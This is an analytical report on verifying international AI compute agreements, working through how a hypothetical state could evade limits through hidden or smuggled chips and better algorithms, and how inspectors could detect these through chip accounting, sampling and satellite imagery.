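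Maintenance is much harder. Microsoft's servers contained no graphics chips, and nobody could repair the ones that failed. A large training cluster needs constant attention. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day run by Meta on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. But a rich state could install plenty of spare equipment and accept long delays. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are less likely than underground or disguised ones on land, but they don't rule them out.

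Underwater sites therefore stay on State A's list, as an unlikely version of the hidden site that several routes require. The conclusion also depends on the number of chips. State A could reach its threshold with 10,000 chips, which at Meta's rate would be interrupted only about once every five hours. Analysts would have to repeat the test at that size before relying much on the result.

### Checking the list against published ones

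Several papers divide up the problem of verifying AI agreements, and each division is a useful check on State A's list. The simplest division, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), separates unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) go further by modifying an IAEA framework to make it logically valid. The resulting tree divides all large-scale use of AI chips into declared and undeclared use. A declared use breaks the rules if the declaration is false, or if it is true but describes something forbidden. An undeclared use can take place on declared or undeclared chips. If inspectors rule out all four possibilities, no large-scale use of AI chips has broken the rules.

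That is the closest anyone has come to a proof of completeness, but it covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily. State A could therefore satisfy all four branches of their tree and still run a stolen model on a few chips.

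Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem by where the chips are. Inspectors must stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, ensure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and find existing undeclared chips. The paper excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which are a route for State A, and leaves the question of whether they could be used for a violation to later work.

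Their treatment of hidden chips has another gap. They start from the principle that inspectors must monitor every combination of chips above the threshold, but later define success as leaving no *facility* above the threshold unknown. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, State A could hide 15,000 across ten sites of 1,500 each without any single site exceeding it. Baker and colleagues avoid this by treating scattered chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips more than buildings, partly because distributed training could let many data centres function as one.

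Barnett's fifteen "pathways" cover more ground, but they are ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Five are political conditions, such as public dependence on AI or states' refusal to accept inspections. These don't produce a model, though they can make other routes easier, and Barnett tabulates these links. The failure of restrictions on research is also a condition. Another pathway, the development of a dangerous model, is the end point of the routes. In another, an AI system spreads on its own after its release, so no state is acquiring it.

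Barnett's remaining seven pathways translate into routes, and one of them, inference scaling, adds a thirteenth candidate to State A's list. State A could take a model that the agreement allows and give it much more computing time per task on its declared chips. This route was not in the table of ingredients because the table listed chips only as an input to training.

The table below shows where State A's original twelve routes would fall in each scheme.

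| Route | Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Undeclared use of declared chips, or false declaration | Monitored facility breaks the rules | Subverted monitoring |
| Diversion | Undeclared chips | Monitored facility breaks the rules | Untracked existing chips |
| Old stock | Undeclared chips | Hidden chips | Untracked existing chips |
| Secret imports | Undeclared chips | New chips | Untracked existing chips |
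| Secret manufacture | Undeclared chips | New chips | Untracked new production |
| Rental | Only if the host state takes part | Only if the host state takes part | No entry |
| Small sites | Undeclared chips | Partly left to later work | Distributed training |
| Uncounted chips | Undeclared chips, if powerful enough in total | Out of scope | No entry |
| Better algorithm | No entry | Appears as a falling threshold | Algorithmic progress |
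| Stolen weights | No entry | No entry | Release or theft of a dangerous model |
| Distillation | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Open-weight model | No entry | No entry | Release or theft of a dangerous model |

No scheme has an entry for distillation, and the two that count chips have almost none in the last four rows. Suppose State A's researchers find an algorithm that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing. State A trains the model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, which 20,000 of its declared chips can do in about two weeks. It has hidden no chips and made no false declaration. An inspectorate with a hardware-only list would correctly report that everything was in order, even though State A had the capability the agreement was meant to control.

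The research might also go unnoticed. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A tenfold gain would probably require bigger tests, which are easier to notice.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, considers an agreement much like State A's, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It separates the ways around the agreement by the kind of problem they create. If a cluster is secret, inspectors have to find it. If several companies or countries share a run, inspectors have to add up the pieces and work out who is responsible. Better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing produces, so they may leave inspectors with nothing to find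 or add up.

This is too coarse to use as a list, and a stolen model doesn't fit it well. It is more useful for assigning the work. Satellite analysts might find a secret cluster, but someone who follows AI research would have to judge whether $10^{26}$ FLOP is still the right threshold.

### When routes combine

State A doesn't have to choose one route. It could train for a while on declared chips, save a copy of the unfinished model, and continue on hidden ones. It could also start from an open-weight model and improve it with a better algorithm. For the second end point, an equally capable model, a rough condition for success is

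$$a\,(C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n) + M \ge 10^{26}.$$

Here $C_1$ to $C_n$ are the FLOP that State A gets from each source of chips. The factor $a$ is the computing the standard algorithm needs divided by the computing State A's algorithm needs, and $M$ is the computing State A saves by starting from an existing model. A better algorithm multiplies the combined FLOP from all the chip sources. The first end point counts only the raw total, so $a$ is 1 and $M$ is zero.

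Suppose State A has a hidden site with 2,000 H100-equivalents. On its own, the site would need about four years to do $10^{26}$ FLOP, so it fails the two-year test. With an algorithm that is three times as efficient, it would need about 16 months. If State A also started from an open-weight model worth $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, it would need less than ten months. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and neither advantage would take about as long and be easier to find.

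State A could use the same algorithm on its declared chips and finish much sooner. But inspectors there might notice an unfamiliar method or a surprisingly strong model, so State A still has a reason to combine the algorithm with a hidden run. The formula also oversimplifies, because $a$ for a small hidden run may differ from the figure in a published paper. Scher cites evidence that several of the most important algorithmic improvements give different benefits at small and large scale.

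A state could also combine chip sources. Baker and colleagues note that small violations in two branches of their tree could add up to a large one. State A could do half of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run on declared chips, using about 2 per cent of their yearly output, and the other half on 5,000 hidden chips in just under ten months. Inspectors looking for a full $10^{26}$ FLOP in each place might miss both halves.

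Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the limit for each branch, for example to half the overall threshold. With $n$ branches, limiting each to $1/n$ of the threshold would guarantee that undetected pieces could not add up to a full violation, but only if inspectors can reliably detect anything above that limit. Each extra branch lowers the limit and so makes detection harder.

Analysts should test combinations of routes before removing any single route. Otherwise they will discard the 2,000-chip site without considering it together with a better algorithm. With secret manufacture struck out and longer inference added, State A still has twelve routes and 66 possible pairs, but many of the pairs differ only in where the chips come from. Analysts can therefore add the chip sources into one total and test it against a few values of $a$ and $M$, instead of testing every pair separately.

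## What a verification objective must specify

Each route on State A's list needs a verification objective as specific as the nuclear ones. The IAEA's objectives were vague at first. In the 1970s, its standard agreement called for "timely detection" of "significant quantities" but defined neither term. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts how an advisory group worked on the terms for several years. In 1977 the group proposed numbers for the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning.

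An objective therefore has five parts, including the event that inspectors must detect. For the diversion route, an objective might be to detect the removal of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents from State A's declared data centres within 30 days, with a probability of 90 per cent and no more than one false accusation in ten years. These figures are illustrative.

### The amount, the deadline and the errors

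The smallest amount that an objective treats as significant largely determines the cost of verification. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because the two make different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

Chips behave the same way. Suppose inspectors pick $s$ chips at random from State A's register and ask to see each one. If State A has removed a share $q$ of them, the chance that every chip on the inspectors' list is still there is $(1-q)^s$. To notice with probability $p$, the inspectors need

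$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

If State A has removed 10,000 of its 200,000 chips, a sample of 45 gives a 90 per cent chance of noticing. The same chance requires a sample of 91 if 5,000 chips are missing, and 460 if 1,000 are missing.

The amount also has to allow for combined routes. A hidden site with 2,000 chips was enough for State A once it had a better algorithm and started from an open-weight model, so an objective set at 10,000 chips would not cover it. But inspectors may not be able to detect the amount that matters. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10,000 H100-equivalents as a detectable size for a facility, but the number comes from a single analysis, and they say it doesn't establish how small a facility inspectors could find.

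The deadline for detecting a violation should leave other states enough time to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. Cochran complains that the IAEA's deadlines ignore this. He argues that for plutonium metal, both the one-month goal and the conversion time are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake, since Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't specify the response.

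*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) defines two errors an inspector can make: raising an alarm when the other side has behaved legally, and raising none when it hasn't. With a given test, inspectors can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If they ran a monthly test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate at each of 20 data centres, they would wrongly accuse State A more than twice a year on average. Requiring a second, independent test to agree would cut that to about once in 40 years. But if each test catches 90 per cent of violations, the two together catch only 81 per cent, and the second test uses up some of the warning time.

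### How long a training run lasts

Warning time also depends on how quickly State A could finish. If a run needs $C$ FLOP and uses $n$ chips, each with a full speed of $v$ FLOP a second, at a utilisation $u$ (the share of full speed that the run achieves), it lasts

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,v\,u}.$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation takes $10^{26} / (10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4)$, or 25 million seconds (about 289 days). The last column below assumes that inspectors notice the run 30 days after it starts.

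| H100-equivalents | Days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP | Days of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,447 | 1,417 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 259 |
| 24,000 | 121 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 29 | None |
| 200,000 | 14 | None |

If the other parties need 90 days to respond, an objective that attaches to the run itself works only up to about 24,000 chips.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an unusually complete objective for AI, which is to detect any training run above a set number of FLOP, with a probability of 90 per cent, within 30 days of the run's end. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests a lower alarm threshold and continuous sampling. This works for a cluster of 10,000 chips, which takes 29 days to reach a tenth of State A's limit and another 260 to reach the rest. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches a tenth of the limit in three days and all of it in 29, so no alarm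 threshold could give inspectors more than 29 days' warning.

So for large clusters, the objective has to attach to an earlier step, such as assembling the chips. The time gained is limited because State A can start training before the last chip is installed. Suppose it installs 10,000 chips a month until it has 100,000. If it waits for all of them, it finishes training about 330 days after installation begins. If it trains on the chips as they arrive, it reaches $10^{26}$ FLOP on about day 132, with 44,000 installed. Inspectors who notice the first 10,000 on day 60 would have 72 days of warning. That is still less than 90, so they would need to notice a smaller number of chips or notice them sooner.

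### When cheating stops paying

The detection probability could be the lowest one that deters State A. Let $G$ be what State A gains, compared with complying, if it cheats and nobody catches it, and let $L$ be what it loses if somebody does. By the same rule as in Listner and colleagues' nuclear game, cheating doesn't pay if the detection probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), for example, models a pause in AI development agreed by two countries. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without being caught is worth 3.2, and being caught is worth 1.0 because the other country then resumes the race. So $G$ is 0.7, $L$ is 1.5, and cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying when the detection probability exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

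The deterrence figure of 32 per cent is much lower than the 90 per cent in the sample objective, but at that level 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed. Parties who think one success would be a catastrophe can't rely on it.

The condition also assumes that the cheat cares only about the average outcome, cheats once, and is certain to suffer the loss if caught. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit companies that fine-tune models for clients, states these assumptions alongside the same formula. In one of its examples, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a violation, so the loss must be more than 19 times the gain.

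States often fail to punish violations they know about. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses the same threshold for an aggressor facing a coalition that votes on its response. Its model is deliberately unrealistic, but it rightly includes the coalition's decision in the probability of punishment. If the parties to State A's agreement acted on only half their findings, inspectors would need a 64 per cent chance of detection to produce the 32 per cent chance of punishment in the example.

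False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less safe. If State A faces the same loss with probability $\alpha$ even when it complies, the condition becomes $p > (G + \alpha L)/(G + L)$. A false alarm rate of 10 per cent would raise the threshold in the example from 32 to 39 per cent.

A state can also choose when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count them. Suppose the inspector has six visits in twelve months and always catches a violation during a visit, the state will cheat at most once, and $G$ and $L$ are equal. By the simple rule, a 50 per cent chance of a visit each month should leave the state with nothing to gain. By von Stengel's formula, the state can still expect to gain about 18 per cent of $G$, because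 it can wait to see whether the inspector uses up the visits early. An inspectorate would do better without a yearly quota that State A can count.

### Gan's agreement clock

In these examples the deadline stays fixed throughout the agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that it should get shorter. His model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

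Suppose both countries agree to pause. Their AI models stay the same, but their chip stocks double every six months. In the model, quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has the same distance to cover as one that starts early, but has more chips. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months by month 24.

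Gan treats the catch-up time as the window in which the leader must detect the cheating and restart. If monitoring produces $m$ findings a month on average when someone cheats, the chance of at least one finding in a window of $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. To reach the 32 per cent chance that deters cheating, $mw$ must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs more monitoring.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and each unit of $m$ reduces that advantage by 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. With that much monitoring, the window must last at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing.

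| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Even at the start, when the window is longest, the most monitoring these countries would accept gives only a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. A target of 90 per cent would require about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and on these figures both countries would refuse it.

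Almost every input is an assumption. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the growth rate of computing, the cost of monitoring and the payoffs, and says there is no evidence on which to base the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. He also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months, assumes the other country responds instantly, and leaves out false findings.

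The date moves a lot when these inputs change:

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks, from 12 months | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never pays |
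| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

A more basic objection is that the follower gains only a temporary lead. If it cheats from the start and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final modelled milestone first, at month 39.6. Gan accepts that his result requires a temporary lead to be valuable in itself. The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. If governments believed a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in the underlying scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. No amount of monitoring could deter cheating until month 6.1, and cooperation would last only until month 10.4.

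So month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real agreement. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth in computing and holds in every variation that has a window. An objective for a long pause should therefore have a deadline that gets shorter over time. A one-year deadline suits the first month of Gan's pause. But if the follower started cheating in month 12 and inspectors caught it ten months later, they would have met that deadline after the follower had already overtaken the leader. The parties could also limit new chips, which would make the window shrink more slowly.

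### Four kinds of objective

A deadline and a probability mean different things depending on what inspectors are asked to do. The simplest objective is to count a stock, such as State A's declared chips. Two of the goals that Scher and Thiergart set for verification are to locate AI computing and to check that known computing isn't being used for a large training run. Locating computing is a matter of counting, and chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a single object with a serial number that is either present or missing. Cochran reports that a reprocessing plant's books typically fail to balance by 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material processed. At a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the discrepancy could be as much as a significant quantity. But a chip count covers only registered chips, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate many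 of those already sold.

Checking that known chips aren't doing a forbidden run means detecting an activity that may be over before inspectors arrive, so they need a record of it. Shavit proposes that chips save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The owner would have to match each fingerprint to the records of a permitted run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. By his formula, inspecting about two dozen of State A's 200,000 chips every 30 days would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reached $10^{26}$ FLOP. For a limit of about $10^{25}$ FLOP and a world stock of ten million faster chips, he estimates 232,000 checks a year, which would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

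Where inspectors can neither count nor examine the chips, they have to watch for signs, such as unexplained power use or a tip from an employee. False alarms matter most here. Suppose one of 1,000 large buildings hides a cluster, and a sign flags 90 per cent of real clusters and 5 per cent of innocent buildings. Inspectors would have about 51 buildings to check, at most one of which would hold the cluster. The objective should therefore require a quick second check of each flagged building before any accusation. Some signs have no known detection probability. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and staff interviews among their layers of verification but describe the effectiveness of both as unclear, so an objective that assigned either a figure of 90 per cent would have no basis for it.

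On some routes, the main example being better algorithms, inspectors can't detect anything in time. The remaining option is to revise the computing threshold on a schedule. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says the threshold should ideally change as algorithms improve so that it keeps covering high-risk development. The objective then specifies a date for the revision and a rule for setting the new threshold, instead of a detection probability.

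The parties have to lower the threshold before algorithmic progress makes it too high. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threshold that is right in January is three times too high by December. With yearly reviews, the parties would have to set it at about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in January for it to remain low enough until the next review. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach that level in 96 days instead of 289, so the inspectors' other objectives would need smaller amounts and shorter deadlines. Revising the threshold also doesn't address the risk of a stolen model.

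## Hidden chips and hidden data centres

State A might leave some chips out of its first declaration, smuggle some in later, make some at home without reporting them, or keep some on military sites that inspectors can't enter. Inspectors can use suppliers' records to work out how many chips are missing, or they can look for the building that houses them.

### Following chips from the factory

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's books by comparing what went in with what came out and what is still there. For a country's chips, the same balance is

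$$U = P + I - X - R - D.$$

The unaccounted stock is $U = P + I - X - R - D$, where $P$ is the number of chips made in the country, $I$ the number imported, $X$ the number exported, $R$ the number scrapped in front of inspectors, and $D$ the number declared.

Inspectors can check the balance at several points because several companies handle a chip before it is used. One factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. Another company builds the finished chips into servers and ships the servers to a data centre. At each handover, one company's deliveries should match the next company's receipts.

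Very few companies are involved in making frontier chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM for frontier chips at scale, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing a handful of plants.

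Inspectors can also check reported chip production against component deliveries. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of HBM. If memory makers had delivered eight million stacks for it and Nvidia reported 900,000 chips, inspectors would want to know what had happened to the other 800,000 stacks. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a public database that already estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use.

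Once inspectors have located a chip, they have to keep track of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest visits and security cameras, which are available now. They also describe hardware that would let a chip prove its rough location by answering signals from distant servers, since the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from them. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply, so chips would first need better protection against tampering. Many data centres don't train AI, which MIRI's *Summary* of their paper gives as another reason to track chips instead of buildings.

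Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to keep working as the compute threshold falls, because it follows each chip individually. However, thefts in transit would matter more if a few hundred chips were enough for a violation. Their analysis is purely technical and leaves out the objections that companies and governments would raise to having inspectors in their factories.

### Chips bought before the agreement

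Tracking new chips doesn't cover those already sold, which Barnett considers much harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, though Epoch's figures count H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

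Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but the limit is about a hundred times the 10,000 H100-equivalents State A would need to finish its run in ten months. It is also sensitive to ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. Correcting this removed about a million H100-equivalents, as many as the entire unaccounted-for remainder.

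Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI had identified held only 15 per cent of the world's stock, although it had looked only for large ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. These five companies' records would therefore cover most of the stock, but a hidden cluster is more likely to come from the other 29 per cent.

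State A can use this route only if it has already bought the chips and has somewhere to run them. Inspectors have the best chance of finding hidden chips at the first declaration, when they can compare State A's figures with the sellers' invoices and shipping records. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so inspectors should ask for records from well before the negotiations began. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for a surge in imports that a country's known data centres can't explain. After the first declaration, the chips may not move again, so inspectors will depend more on insiders and on signs from the building.

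If the agreement tracks all new chips, inspectors need to search for old ones only at the start, but the search gets larger the longer governments wait. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at the same rate and inspectors failed to trace 5 per cent of it, 1 million untraced chips would become 2.5 million after a year's delay.

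### What smuggling to China shows

The best evidence on smuggling comes from China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

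Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption about how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch assumed a share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases also account for about 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer allegedly diverted servers worth 2.5 billion dollars. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026 and that he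 pleaded not guilty.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and it looks much like chip accounting. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. An inspectorate would at least know which company to ask and roughly how many chips to ask about.

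Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It estimated that 140,000 were smuggled that year, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch reused parts of the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

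A smuggler needs a supplier, money and usually a third country to ship through, and each leaves records. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian businessman accused of sending restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the evidence in the indictment includes an order of about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers and a packing list that showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator then allegedly emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

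At that price, and with the usual eight chips in each server, 300 million dollars would buy about 8,500 H100s. The real shipments included weaker chips, so they probably provided less computing power, but this single alleged scheme still came close to supplying what State A needs. The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the arrest came about two years later, long after State A would have finished its run. However, investigators may know of a case long before the public does. In the Super Micro case, Epoch notes a long gap between the US Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the front company and the indictment.

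Other cases are similar. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had sold or leased advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

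Trade statistics can reveal smuggling even when no witness reports it. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports to China. Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments worth 13.4 million dollars over three years, and 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese university procurement records.

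A single check at delivery isn't enough. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch still includes those 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling.

These figures don't apply directly to State A. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and customs officers record the imports. If State A's government were doing the smuggling, it could hide both the sales and the imports. But US rules currently let companies ship these chips to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence. Under an agreement that tracked every chip, buyers there would have to show inspectors later that they still had them. We can't tell from the Chinese evidence which difference matters more.

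### Undeclared production

Analysts removed a secret chip plant from State A's list because one would be hard to hide. A country with known plants could more simply report fewer chips than it makes. China is the most important case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. These chips are comparatively weak, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

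Memory is the narrowest point. Epoch divides Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might produce around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's dies. Export controls also keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch thinks Huawei could reach 12 to 18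 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030.

These limits matter a great deal in competing with Nvidia, but they should give inspectors little reassurance. Huawei's estimated output in 2026 is about 2,400 H100-equivalents a day, so about four days' production would fill a hidden cluster of 10,000. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for about 99 per cent of the year's chips.

Inspectors would need to count the wafers and memory stacks entering the plants, as well as the chips leaving. Faulty dies make this difficult. If inspectors thought that 59 per cent of dies worked when 60 per cent did, they would miss about 1.7 per cent of the good ones. At Huawei's scale, that is nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents a year. Inspectors should therefore also count the rejected dies and watch the plant destroy them.

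Taking a chip apart can show who supplied its components. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Inspectors who obtained a suspicious chip could identify its suppliers in the same way, then check their records for components that were unaccounted for.

### How small a data centre can satellites find?

If the books leave some chips missing, inspectors can search for the building. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign fades as the building gets smaller:

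| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

The 10,000-chip site stands out because its cooling is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1,000-chip site does not stand out in this way. The counts come from a 2023 study that probably missed many company-owned and Chinese data centres.

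Electricity records provide a separate check, since a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and some data centres generate their own power. Instruments that detect vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site, so they aren't much use for searching a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and might fail below that. That number comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program for classifying buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but there were only four of those, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

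Missing four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Cooling towers become economical at around 5 to 10 megawatts, which offers some independent support for the higher end. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

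Whether 10 megawatts corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents also depends on the chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips would draw 21 megawatts, making them easier to find than Nvidia chips with the same computing power. Newer chips have the opposite effect. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, so a given amount of computing will need less cooling each year. Inspectors should state their detection limit in megawatts and recalculate its equivalent in chips for each generation.

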